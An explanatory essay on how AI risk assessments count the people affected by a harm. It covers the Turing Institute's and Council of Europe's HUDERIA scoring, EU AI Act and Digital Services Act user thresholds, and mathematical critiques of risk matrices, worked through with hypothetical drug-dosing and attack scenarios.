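But the example doesn't quite fit the Turing Institute's question, which covers everyone the system affects. A tool that handles all the patients of a national health service would affect millions and get the highest breadth score. The rare disease falls in the lowest band only if the assessor counts just the people this particular harm would reach. Counting everyone exposed avoids the low score, but it would also give the top score to a fault that harmed a single patient.

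### The case for absolute numbers

The main argument for absolute numbers is that each victim counts equally. If an AI system denies treatment to 5,000 people, a percentage scale would put the harm at 100 per cent when 5,000 people have the disease and at 1 per cent when 500,000 do, even though the same number go without treatment. A fault that hurt 1 per cent of a billion users would also look narrow, although it had ten million victims.

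Asteroid researchers had the same problem when they compared places by their share of the total risk. *On the influence of impact effect modelling for global asteroid impact risk* points out that converting the results to relative risk removes the information about how many casualties to expect. A health service that had to treat or compensate the victims of an AI error would also need to know how many to expect.

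Percentages also depend on how the assessor defines the group. If the health service has 50 million patients, the 5,000 with the rare disease are 0.01 per cent of them. Mantelero seems to define the group differently in different examples. For a facial recognition system trained mainly on white faces, the comparison group is everyone who might interact with it, so exposure is limited to its non-white members. If Mantelero had treated the health system the same way, the comparison group would have been all its patients, and exposure would have been tiny.

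An assessor can raise or lower the percentage by choosing a narrower or wider group. The five patients who died are 0.0125 per cent of those who consulted the chatbot, 10 per cent of those who got the wrong dose, and perhaps all of those who also had a certain kidney condition. A headcount is harder to manipulate this way, although an assessor can still split one harm into several entries.

A low breadth score doesn't always produce a low overall rating. In the Turing Institute's scheme, a catastrophic harm from a system that affects up to 10,000 people is already "high risk" if the team considers it possible. If the team answers an earlier question by saying that the system will operate in a sector where it could disproportionately affect vulnerable people, it gets a warning of a major risk factor, however many people the system affects.

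These arguments support keeping the headcount, but the percentage is still useful because it shows how unevenly the harm falls across groups. The headcount shows how much harm there is. An assessor who records both can see that the rare-disease fault affects few people but nearly everyone in one group.

### HUDERIA as published in 2026

The Council of Europe dropped the four bands when it turned the Turing Institute's proposal into official guidance, the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). The document combines a method that the Council's Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025 with supporting material that the committee approved a year later.

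HUDERIA's "scope" covers the number of people affected, the vulnerability or protected characteristics of individuals and groups, and the time frame of the impacts. Assessors also consider how effects could accumulate for people alive now and for those the system might affect in future. An AI tool that does little damage alone could do more damage alongside similar tools, or reinforce an older pattern of discrimination.

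The guidance addresses Mantelero's concern by defining the "level of exposure" as the proportion of a group that an AI system adversely affects. Exposure is high when that proportion is very large. The Council of Europe gives the example of people on low incomes, who may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits. In asteroid research, by contrast, exposure is the number of people in danger, and the affected share is called vulnerability.

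An assessor of the rare-disease case could therefore record 5,000 people, exposure of 100 per cent, the patients' vulnerability, and how many years the discrimination might last. The Council of Europe suggests that any method for combining the ratings could account for human rights harms with low scope and high gravity, as well as those with high scope and low gravity. Five deaths from a wrong dose are an example of the first kind. For harm to democracy and the rule of law, the Council points instead to wide and long-lasting effects.

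This helps teams measure scope more than it helps them rank risks. HUDERIA has no fixed scores for scope and no rule for weighing harm to 5,000 people against harm to 100 per cent of a group. Teams can use a matrix, a calculation or a set of written rules, so two teams with the same facts could give the rare-disease case different priorities.

The wide definition also makes double counting easier. HUDERIA includes duration in scope, but an assessor may already have considered it when judging how serious the harm is for each person. A harm that lasts ten years has greater magnitude than one that lasts a week because it is worse for each victim, and if it also reaches new people every year, its breadth increases too. Vulnerability can also be counted twice, because a vulnerable group may be more likely to suffer a harm, may suffer more from it, or both. The guidance covers the higher likelihood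 under scope and the greater suffering under gravity.

#### Headcounts without fixed bands

The supporting material still asks how many people a system would affect if it "scales optimally", but gives examples in place of bands:

- **Small:** a chatbot for survivors of domestic violence, run by a local charity with 60 employees
- **Moderate:** a tool that filters about 10,000 job applicants a year
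- **Large:** a system that flags "at-risk" patients among 1.2 million health insurance customers
- **Very large:** an identity platform that controls access to social protection for over 50 million people

Under the Turing Institute's bands, the job tool would have been in the lowest category if the team counted one year of applicants. The last two systems would both have been in the highest, but the new examples separate them.

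The smallest example shows that a headcount can miss the people at risk. The 60 people counted are the charity's staff, but the people who could be harmed are the survivors asking about shelters and legal rights. If the chatbot sent one of them to an unsafe address, the harm could be grave however small the charity was.

#### Triage

The ratings feed into a step called triage, which exempts minimal-risk and low-risk systems from the full process. Triage also produces an initial decision on whether to build or use a system at all.

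The assessors can stop after triage if the impacts are insignificant or unlikely, or if the organisation abandons the system because it is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If they find serious potential impacts, they may go on to consult the people affected, carry out a detailed assessment and plan how to reduce the harm.

To help with the initial decision, assessors consider a set of "zero questions": whether an existing technology could do the job better, whether the effects would be fair across groups, whether the data are good enough, and how people might misuse the system. In the rare-disease case, fairness could matter more than the number of people affected.

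HUDERIA sets no number of people above which a system automatically goes through the full process. It is also not legally binding. States that join the Council of Europe's treaty on AI must meet the treaty's requirements for managing risk, but they can use HUDERIA, adapt it or choose another method.

### How EU law counts people

The European Union has binding rules that refer to the number of people affected, but the method of counting varies. The table compares two tests from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, with one from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online services.

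| Test | Who counts | Threshold | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 7** | People whom a type of AI system could harm | None | The Commission adds a use of AI to the high-risk list |
| **AI Act, Annex XIII** | Registered business users in the EU, and registered end users | 10,000 businesses; none for end users | The Commission designates a general-purpose model as a systemic risk |
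| **Digital Services Act** | Average monthly users in the EU | 45 million | The service must assess and reduce systemic risks |

#### Article 7 of the AI Act

Article 7 sets out how the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add to the list of high-risk uses of AI. One criterion in the version adopted in 2024 is the extent of the possible harm, including its intensity and whether it could affect multiple people or disproportionately affect a particular group.

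This is the closest of the three EU tests to a matrix of magnitude and breadth. Intensity is magnitude, and the criterion includes both ways of measuring breadth, joined by "or". Discrimination against 5,000 people with a rare disease could therefore count through its effect on the group, even if 5,000 seemed a small number. But this is only one of several criteria. Another is how easily people can reverse the outcome, and the article gives no weights.

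Article 27 of the AI Act, the subject of Mantelero's paper, similarly requires certain organisations assessing their own use of a high-risk system to identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected. It doesn't set a numerical threshold.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment delayed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

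#### Business users and end users

General-purpose models can do many different tasks, so nobody can list all the people they might affect. The AI Act places extra obligations on developers of models with "systemic risk". A model can qualify because of the computing power used to train it, but the European Commission can also designate one after an overall assessment. *Recital 111* of the Act includes the number of business and end users among the criteria for that assessment.

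Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion with no threshold.

The number of business users is a rough guide to how many people a model affects. One bank might use a model to screen millions of loan applicants, while thousands of small firms might use it only to tidy up their emails. The loan applicants wouldn't be counted unless they had registered to use the model themselves. User counts still indicate how widely a fault in the model could spread, which is useful when regulators don't yet know what the fault will be.

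#### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The DSA places its strictest obligations on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. This threshold is an absolute number based on a percentage, about a tenth of the EU's population.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that OpenAI's ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU over the six months to 31 March 2026, more than three times the Act's threshold for designation.

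By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with duties that include assessing and reducing systemic risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections. These duties apply only to services with enough users, so the threshold is applied before the risk assessment. Some US state laws have thresholds that refer to deaths and injuries, but this one counts only users. A chatbot with 44 million users would be exempt even if it harmed more people than ChatGPT did.

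A small change in use can also affect whether a service stays designated. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day, had estimated its EU audience at 46.6 million. A fall of less than 4 per cent would put it below the threshold, and the Commission can revoke a designation if a service stays there for a whole year.

The 159.1 million also leaves out people who use ChatGPT without its search function, and many conversations don't involve a web search, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. The Commission hasn't settled whether the strictest duties extend to ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that chat could count as a "related system",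 whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. If it doesn't, a wrong drug dose given without a web search might fall outside the assessment.

User counts are least informative when an AI system harms people who don't use it. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act addresses one such harm by prohibiting AI systems designed to generate or manipulate realistic intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The prohibition applies from 2 December 2026, regardless of how many people use a system or are harmed by it.

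## Combining the two scores

The simplest way to combine magnitude and breadth is to multiply them:

**Total harm = magnitude × number of people harmed**

This works only if magnitude is an amount, such as disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). A fault that causes a tenth of a DALY for each of 1,000 people causes 100 DALYs in total, the same as the five deaths from the wrong drug dose. Some philosophers deny that harms to different people add up in this way. Total harm is still a useful standard for checking a matrix, because most scoring methods are rough substitutes for it.

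### Lines of equal total harm

Many other combinations give a total of 100, such as 100 units of harm to one person or one unit to 100 people. On a graph of magnitude against breadth, these combinations form a hyperbola, a curve that drops steeply and then flattens out. The cells of a matrix are rectangles, so the curve cuts across them, and a single cell can contain combinations with very different totals.

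Suppose a cell covers harms of 1 to 10 units each to between 1,000 and 10,000 people. The total harm in that cell can range from 1,000 to 100,000 units. The cell above covers harms of 10 to 100 units to the same number of people, so it would normally get a higher rating. But 11 units of harm to 1,100 people come to 12,100, while 9 units to 9,000 people come to 81,000, so the smaller total would get the higher rating.

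### Logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis, each step multiplies the amount, so the marks might read 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The curves then become straight diagonal lines, as the UK Ministry of Defence notes for matrices of likelihood and consequence. The lines are straight because logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

**log(total harm) = log(magnitude) + log(number of people)**

An assessor can add the two scores instead of multiplying severity by the number of people affected, provided that a point stands for the same multiple on both axes. If each point means a factor of ten, a harm of 10 units to each of 1,000 people totals 10,000 units and scores 1 + 3 = 4. A harm of 100 units to each of 100 people has the same total and the same score, 2 + 2 = 4.

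Sorting the amounts into bands still loses information. With tenfold bands, two harms whose scores differ by one point may be ranked in the wrong order, but if the scores differ by two points or more, the order is right.

Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommended logarithmic axes because they better separate hazards of very different sizes. AI harms also vary widely in size. If an axis ran from zero to 20 million people in five equal bands, the lowest band would include everything from one victim to four million. But even experts can have trouble reading logarithmic scales.

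A common mistake is to multiply scores that only show rank order. Wolters Kluwer, a software and information company, found an example in safety guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. The numbers in its matrix imply that a "remote" chance of a "hazardous" outcome is twice as risky as an "improbable" chance of a "major" one, but the labels give no basis for that ratio.

### The Turing Institute's formula

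The Alan Turing Institute's 2021 proposal for the Council of Europe adds its scores:

**Risk index = gravity + people affected + likelihood**

Gravity is 1 for a minor or moderate harm, 2 for a serious one, 3 for a critical one and 4 for a catastrophic one. The project team scores the worst case. The score for people affected rises from 0.5 for up to 10,000 people to 2 for more than a million. Likelihood is 1 for "unlikely", 2 for "possible", 3 for "likely" and 4 for "very likely".

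The index ranges from 2.5 to 10. An index of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

Leslie and colleagues added the scores because they considered the categories roughly logarithmic. Each tenfold rise in the number of people affected adds half a point, at least in the middle of the range. One gravity level adds a whole point, so it offsets roughly a hundredfold change in the number of people. A critical harm (3) from a system that affects 2 million people (2) has a severity score of 5, the same as a catastrophic harm (4) from one that affects 20,000 (1).

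The effect of this exchange rate depends on which harms count as critical. In the sample report, users' confusion about whether they are dealing with a machine has a gravity of 3, only one level below loss of life. The formula would therefore treat confusing 2 million people as at least as severe as killing 20,000.

Severity scores track total harm only if each gravity level is about 100 times as bad as the one below. If each level were ten times as bad, a hundredfold increase in victims would count for no more than a tenfold increase in gravity. The proposal describes the levels in words and doesn't give a ratio between them.

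#### Two worked cases

The table compares a rare, catastrophic harm that affects a few thousand people with a minor harm that is very likely to affect more than a million. In the last row, the catastrophic harm affects far more people.

| Harm | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Index | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic, 5,000 people, unlikely** | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | Moderate |
| **Minor, over 1 million people, very likely** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | High |
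| **Catastrophic, 1 billion people, unlikely** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | High |

On severity alone, the catastrophic harm to 5,000 people scores 4.5 and the minor harm scores 3. Likelihood adds one point to the catastrophic harm and four to the minor one, so the minor harm ranks higher, with 7 points to 5.5.

The score for people affected stops rising at a million, so an unlikely failure that killed a billion people would get the same index as the minor harm.

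If a risk is rated "moderate" or "high", the team should consult experts and stakeholders about whether it is tolerable. If the project's highest rating is "high", the team should also apply full diligence and involve stakeholders throughout the project. If the highest is "moderate", a more targeted approach may be enough.

A catastrophic harm can't be rated "low" because it never scores below 5.5, and a minor harm can't be rated "very high" because it never scores above 7. These limits come from the arithmetic. No rule raises a rating because a harm is catastrophic.

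If a team rates a risk "moderate" or "high" but scores its likelihood as "unlikely", it should consult experts and stakeholders to check that the likelihood score isn't too optimistic. In the 5,000-person case, a score of "possible" would already make the rating "high".

The recommendation that large, long-lasting projects have an oversight board could apply to the minor harm but not to the 5,000-person case. Separately from the index, some answers to the proposal's questionnaire count as "prohibitive" risk factors, which call for preventive action.

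One of the proposal's examples doesn't fit the formula. Leslie and colleagues state that a serious harm from a system affecting up to 10,000 people is high risk if it is likely. But its scores add up to 5.5 (2 + 0.5 + 3), which is moderate risk. A critical harm would score 6.5, which is high risk.

The index is only an early check, and Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that it may be coarse. A half-point error therefore matters less than it would in a final decision, but a team that gets a "moderate" rating may still do less work to reduce the risk.

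### Mantelero's objections

Mantelero objects that the formula's weights are arbitrary. Severity can contribute up to 6 points and likelihood up to 4. Leslie and colleagues explain why severity should count for more, following the United Nations' approach to human rights, but not why the ratio should be 6 to 4.

*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, Naval Postgraduate School, 2011) criticises a US Army matrix that uses the same unexplained ratio, with a weight of 0.6 for consequence and 0.4 for likelihood. Wall describes the weighted scores as multiplied, but the numbers in the matrix come from adding them. For example, an "almost certain" event (5) with "negligible" consequences (1) scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. Weights like these can change the order of risks only when the scores are added, because multiplying the weighted scores scales every result by the same 0.24.

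#### Gravity and duration

Mantelero also objects that the gravity scale ties a harm's seriousness to its duration. A "serious" harm causes temporary damage to dignity or integrity, and a "critical" one causes enduring damage. But a serious harm can be irreversible. If an AI system leaks someone's medical record, nobody can make the record secret again, even if the effect on that person's life is limited. An assessor using this scale has to either overstate the leak's gravity or ignore its permanence.

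The link is looser at the top of the scale than Mantelero suggests. The description of "catastrophic" mentions irreversible injury, but it also includes the loss of individual liberty, which can be brief. It also includes harm to the welfare of "entire groups or communities", so the gravity score partly reflects how many people are affected, and an assessor can count the same victims twice.

#### The distribution of ratings

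Mantelero describes the Turing Institute's matrix as polarised, with a small area for medium risk. Of its 36 cells, 9 are low, 7 moderate, 11 high and 9 very high. Moderate is the smallest group, but the high and very high cells stand out more, as they make up more than half the matrix. This fits the precautionary approach that Leslie and colleagues wanted.

Mantelero notes that the matrix also leaves out a severity score of 2, the score for a minor harm from a system that affects 10,001 to 100,000 people. A team can still calculate the index from the formula but won't find the result in the matrix.

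#### Compensation between rights

A broader objection applies to any index that combines several rights. Mantelero argues that, in law, each right needs its own assessment and a small effect on one cannot make up for a large effect on another. For example, good data protection doesn't make a discriminatory credit-scoring system acceptable.

This objection applies more strongly to the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, than to the Turing Institute's formula. By Mantelero's count, effects on fundamental rights can contribute at most 20 of the 126 points in its main impact score, while data management can contribute 44. A system with grave effects on rights could therefore get a modest total if its data management raised few concerns. An agency that earns at least 80 per cent of the maximum points for safeguards also has its total reduced by 15 per cent.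 Mantelero found no evidence for either percentage.

The Turing Institute's formula gives each potential harm its own index, and the highest index determines the general recommendations. A low index for privacy therefore can't offset a high one for discrimination. Within each index, however, a low likelihood or a small number of affected people can still offset high gravity.

Mantelero would replace the numbers with words. Experts would assess each right on four-by-four matrices, with levels from "low" to "very high". With four levels, assessors cannot default to a middle option. The experts would design the matrices for the specific system and record their choices.

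Combining the two scores with a matrix avoids the false precision of a score like 5.5. But someone still has to decide how severe a harm is when it is very grave but takes little effort to reverse. Two teams could also design different matrices, which would make their results hard to compare.

### Cox's results

Leslie and colleagues were aware of a more general, mathematical criticism. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines matrices that combine likelihood and consequence, comparing their ratings with the product of the two. Much of its reasoning also applies to matrices that multiply magnitude by breadth.

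Cox found that a typical matrix has poor resolution. It can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. Many pairs get the same rating, although one risk may be far larger than the other. A matrix can also give a higher rating to the smaller risk.

Cox then worked out what a matrix would need to avoid the worst errors. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains his three conditions:

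- **Weak consistency:** every risk with the top rating is larger than every risk with the bottom rating.
- **Betweenness:** a risk that grows gradually on both axes can't jump from the bottom rating to the top without passing through a middle one.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same rating as far as possible, with exceptions only for the middle ratings.

In a weakly consistent matrix, a top-rated cell can't share an edge with a bottom-rated one. If they did share an edge, a line of equal risk through the middle of it would slope down across both cells, so some points in the bottom-rated cell would have a higher risk than some in the top-rated cell. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three ratings.

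Only one pattern for a three-by-three matrix with three ratings meets all three conditions. Here it is with magnitude and breadth as the axes.

| | Low breadth | Medium breadth | High breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High magnitude** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Medium magnitude** | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Low magnitude** | Low | Low | Low |

On a grid of AI harms, this pattern would give five deaths from a wrong drug dose the same "low" rating as an annoyance to twenty million people. But the proof assumes that both axes start at zero, so every cell along the left and bottom edges contains some risks close to zero. A count of victims starts at one, so if the top row is for deaths, the smallest harm in it is one death, and Cox's conditions don't force the leftmost cell in that row to be "low".

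The Turing Institute's matrix avoids putting "low" and "very high" cells side by side, but it can still break weak consistency because its score for the number of people affected stops rising at a million. A system with a 5 per cent chance of doing serious harm to a billion people scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, which is low risk. A system with a 90 per cent chance of doing equally serious harm to 1.1 million people scores 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, which is very high risk. The expected number of victims is 50 million for the first system and 990,000 for the second.

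#### When a matrix does worse than chance

One of Cox's results concerns risks for which one factor falls as the other rises. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain his example, which uses a two-by-two matrix. A risk is rated "low" if it is low on both axes, "high" if it is high on both, and "medium" otherwise.

Suppose magnitude and breadth each run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing low from high, and their sum is always 0.75. The table shows two such harms.

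| | Magnitude | Breadth | Total harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm A** | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| **Harm B** | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.140 | Low |

Harm B is more than twice as large as harm A but gets the lower rating. All the harms rated "medium" have totals below 0.125, and all those rated "low" have totals of 0.125 or more. The matrix therefore ranks two harms in the wrong order whenever their ratings differ, which is worse than tossing a coin, since a coin would get the order right half the time.

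The result depends on the factors being negatively related. Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox as saying that matrices can be very useful when the factors rise together. Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative relationships to be common, because organisations work hardest to make the most serious hazards rare.

Magnitude and breadth may be similarly related for AI harms, with the more severe harms tending to affect fewer people. A company would probably withdraw a chatbot that was killing people before it killed millions, but a voice assistant that mishears its users might stay on sale for years. The harms that are hardest to compare would then be in opposite corners of the matrix, where its ratings are least reliable.

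### Defences and repairs

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, mostly using Canadian data on donors from 1987 to 1996. They gave each infection a severity score from 10 to 100,000 and multiplied it by the infection's frequency. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's condition requires.

The matrix nevertheless made no ranking errors between "low" and "medium" for the real infections. But its resolution was poor, since the infections rated "low" had calculated risks from 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000.

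The errors appeared only when the researchers added four points from a curve they had fitted to the data. Two of these points got a "medium" rating with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while TT virus, a very common infection of low severity, got a "low" rating despite a risk of 3 in the data and 10 on the fitted curve. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that the problem is real but had limited practical scope in this case. They advised using matrices to inform decisions rather than drive them.

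The calculated risks that the researchers used as a standard also depend on judgement. Epstein-Barr virus, which 90 per cent of donors carried, scores 0.9 × 100 = 90. HIV scores 0.000001 × 100,000 = 0.1 because it was rare. The researchers had judged HIV to be 1,000 times as severe, but it would have to be 900,000 times as severe to get the same score. An AI assessor who multiplied magnitude by breadth would have the same problem, since choosing a different number for the severity of a death could change the ranking.

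Wall goes further, arguing that a risk score means little unless it reflects how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. Someone might reasonably want to avoid one disaster with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 accidents with one death each. A matrix that ranked the disaster higher would be wrong by Cox's standard, even though it reflected that person's preferences.

Other defenders argue that matrices are useful in practice. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that they can mislead, especially when the people using them are inexperienced or biased. But he finds them effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting complex data. In a later reply, Talbot adds that Cox's paper contains only one table of consequence definitions, and that the table is a poor example.

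Better definitions would help assessors agree on which cell a risk belongs in. But the ranking errors would remain even if every assessor agreed, because they come from the cells' rectangular shape.

Logarithmic axes reduce the problem of very large and very small harms sharing a band, but Levine still found matrices "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" when likelihood and consequence are negatively related. A more thorough solution is to use a numerical formula to place each risk on the matrix, as Vatanpour and colleagues describe in drinking-water safety plans in Alberta, Canada. This probably avoids results that are worse than chance, but it relies on valid numbers.

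*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. These methods would be easier to apply to blood infections than to the full range of AI harms, which have no agreed common unit.

There is little evidence on whether matrices lead to better decisions. Cox noted in 2008 that few researchers had tested this rigorously, and engineers writing for the Society of Petroleum Engineers found no published studies showing an improvement. The discussions that matrices prompt may be valuable, as defenders say, but a team could have the same discussions and record magnitude and breadth without combining them into one rating.

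### AI Harmonics

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to rank AI harms when assessors can agree on which harms are worse but not on exactly how much worse. It uses 816 annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. Experts made the annotations in March and April 2024, recording the kind of harm in each incident and who suffered it.

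The method has three steps:

1. Put the affected groups in order of severity. Vei and colleagues used nine groups. From lowest to highest, these were artists and content creators, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public.
2. For each kind of harm, work out what share of the annotations involves each group.
3. Add up the shares from the lowest group to the highest, plot the running total against the groups' ranks, and measure the area under the curve. The result is a score between 0 and 1.

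A kind of harm scores high when it falls mainly on groups near the top of the order. Political and economic harms scored highest.

| Kind of harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 |
| Physical | 0.73 |
| Psychological | 0.73 |
| Emotional and psychological | 0.70 |
| Societal and cultural | 0.70 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 |
| Reputational | 0.67 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 |
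| Financial and business | 0.51 |

Vei and colleagues use "severity" here to mean the rank of the group that suffers the harm, not how badly each person is hurt. A fatal drug dose and a misheard voice command would both have a severity of 6 if the victims were users. The method also counts annotations instead of people, so five victims can count for as much as twenty million. Because the general public ranks highest, the score partly reflects how many people are affected, but only very roughly.

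Vei and colleagues say that the score depends only on the order of the groups, not on the distances between them. But with nine groups, the area under the curve works out as:

**Score = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ 9**

The 0.85 for political and economic harms therefore corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2. Like the mean severity in the expert survey, this average treats the levels as evenly spaced, the assumption the method was meant to avoid.

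The ranking of harms held up well under small changes. When Vei and colleagues swapped up to five randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring groups, the new rankings correlated at 0.97 or higher with one another and with the original. Even after they randomly removed 80 per cent of the annotations, political and economic harms stayed at the top.

Larger changes to the order of the groups make much more difference. When Vei and colleagues allowed any order, the score for political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The order they chose gave 0.85, almost the highest possible. The score for financial and business harms varied less, from 0.35 to 0.67.

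Reversing the order completely would change each score to one minus its current value, putting financial and business harms first and political and economic harms last. Few people would defend that order, but many might rank vulnerable groups above the general public. Vei and colleagues offer their order only as an illustration and let users of the method choose their own.

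## Where likelihood enters

A grid of magnitude and breadth leaves out likelihood. Assessors usually add it by giving it its own score, plotting expected harm, or drawing a separate matrix for each level of likelihood.

The choice of method can change which risk looks worst, even when every victim suffers the same harm. Take three hypothetical AI systems that could kill people:

- **A:** A billion people use an assistant. Each of them has an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying because of it each year.
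- **B:** A model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills a million people.
- **C:** A tool sets drug doses for 5,000 patients. Each of them has an independent 1 per cent chance of dying from its errors each year.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected deaths per year** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| **Standard deviation** | 32 | 31,600 | 7 |
| **Chance of a year with no deaths** | Practically zero | 99.9% | Practically zero |
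| **Individual risk per year** | 1 in a million | Depends on who is exposed | 1 in 100 |

The *standard deviation* measures how much the yearly total typically differs from the average. For n people who each have an independent risk p, it is √(np(1 − p)), or about 32 for A. A would kill between about 940 and 1,060 people in 95 per cent of years. For a single event that kills D people with probability p, it is D√(p(1 − p)), or about 31,600 for B. B would kill nobody in most years, but a million people in a year when the event occurred.

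*Individual risk* is the probability that a given person is harmed. It is 10,000 times as high for C's patients as for A's users, although C causes a twentieth as many deaths. B's individual risk depends on whom the attackers might choose. If the victims could be any million out of a billion people, each person's risk is 1 in a million, the same as in A. If the victims would be everyone in one particular city, each resident's risk is 1 in 1,000.

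TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, converts such probabilities into lost life expectancy. A constant extra risk of 1 in a million a year shortens an average life by about a day. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year shortens it by a little over three years, and C's patients face a risk of 1 in 100.

### A score for likelihood

The Alan Turing Institute's index combines scores for gravity, people affected and likelihood. Death gets the top gravity score, 4. The likelihood score is less obvious, because an assessor could use either the chance that a particular person dies or the chance that anyone does.

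| Case | Index using the risk to one person | Index using the chance of any death |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 (high) | 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 (very high) |
| **B, counting a million people affected** | 4 + 1.5 + 1 = 6.5 (high) | 4 + 1.5 + 1 = 6.5 (high) |
| **C** | 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5 (moderate) | 4 + 0.5 + 4 = 8.5 (very high) |

C has the lowest index in one column and B in the other. Two teams that agree on every fact could still rank the cases differently unless the instructions define which event they are scoring.

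The scores also lose most of the information about rare events. A chance of 1 in 100 and a chance of 1 in a million both count as "unlikely", so making an attack 10,000 times rarer might not change the index.

Narrower bands help with this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a ten-level matrix by Wisakanto and colleagues that uses bands spanning orders of magnitude. Its severity levels run from "marginal" to "globally catastrophic". To choose the likelihood band, an assessor multiplies three probabilities:

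**P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)**

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of being able to help with B's attack. If it can, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone tries, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The chance of a successful attack in a given year is then 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Splitting the estimate this way lets critics dispute one step at a time, but an error in any step carries through to the result.

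### Expected harm on a graph

An assessor can also plot likelihood against the number of deaths on logarithmic axes, where each diagonal line stands for one level of expected harm. A and B lie on the line for 1,000 expected deaths a year, and C lies on the line for 50.

The graph shows that A and B do the same damage on average, which the scores obscured. But it ranks a steady toll and a rare disaster equally, even though B's standard deviation is about 1,000 times A's. A million deaths at once could also overwhelm hospitals and destroy a region's economy, effects that a count of direct deaths leaves out.

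B's average is also much harder to check. A's developer could compare the estimate with actual deaths within a year, but B has a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody for a century. If B's true yearly probability of causing any deaths were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, there would be a 90 per cent chance of ten years without a death, so a decade without one would do little to reveal the mistake.

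A's predictability depends on the deaths being independent, which is a strong assumption for software. A billion people who rely on the same model share its faults, so one bad update could kill many of them in the same week. A's standard deviation would then be much larger, even if its average stayed the same.

### A matrix for each likelihood level

Drawing a separate matrix for each level of likelihood keeps likelihood and severity apart. A planner might have one matrix for harms that happen every year, one for harms with a yearly chance of about 1 in 10, and so on. A and C go on the first matrix, at about 1,000 and 50 deaths respectively. B goes on the 1-in-1,000 matrix, at a million deaths. Readers can see at once that B would be by far the worst if it happened.

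They can't see whether B is more urgent than A. With five likelihood levels, a three-by-three grid becomes 45 cells, and someone has to decide whether "high" on the grid for rare harms means the same as "high" on the grid for yearly ones. The obvious rule, lowering the rating by a fixed amount for every tenfold drop in likelihood, amounts to ranking by expected harm again, with wider bands.

C looks like the mildest case on both the graph and the grids, although its patients are in far more danger than A's users. An assessor who wants to protect those patients has to record individual risk separately.

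### Frequency-number curves

Many hazards don't have one size. An explosion at a chemical plant might kill three people or three hundred, so it would need entries on several grids. Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries put all the sizes on a single graph, the frequency-number or F-N curve:

**F(N) = expected number of events per year that kill N or more people**

This measures *societal risk*, the probability that an event harms a given number of people or more. For rare events, the yearly frequency and the yearly probability are almost the same.

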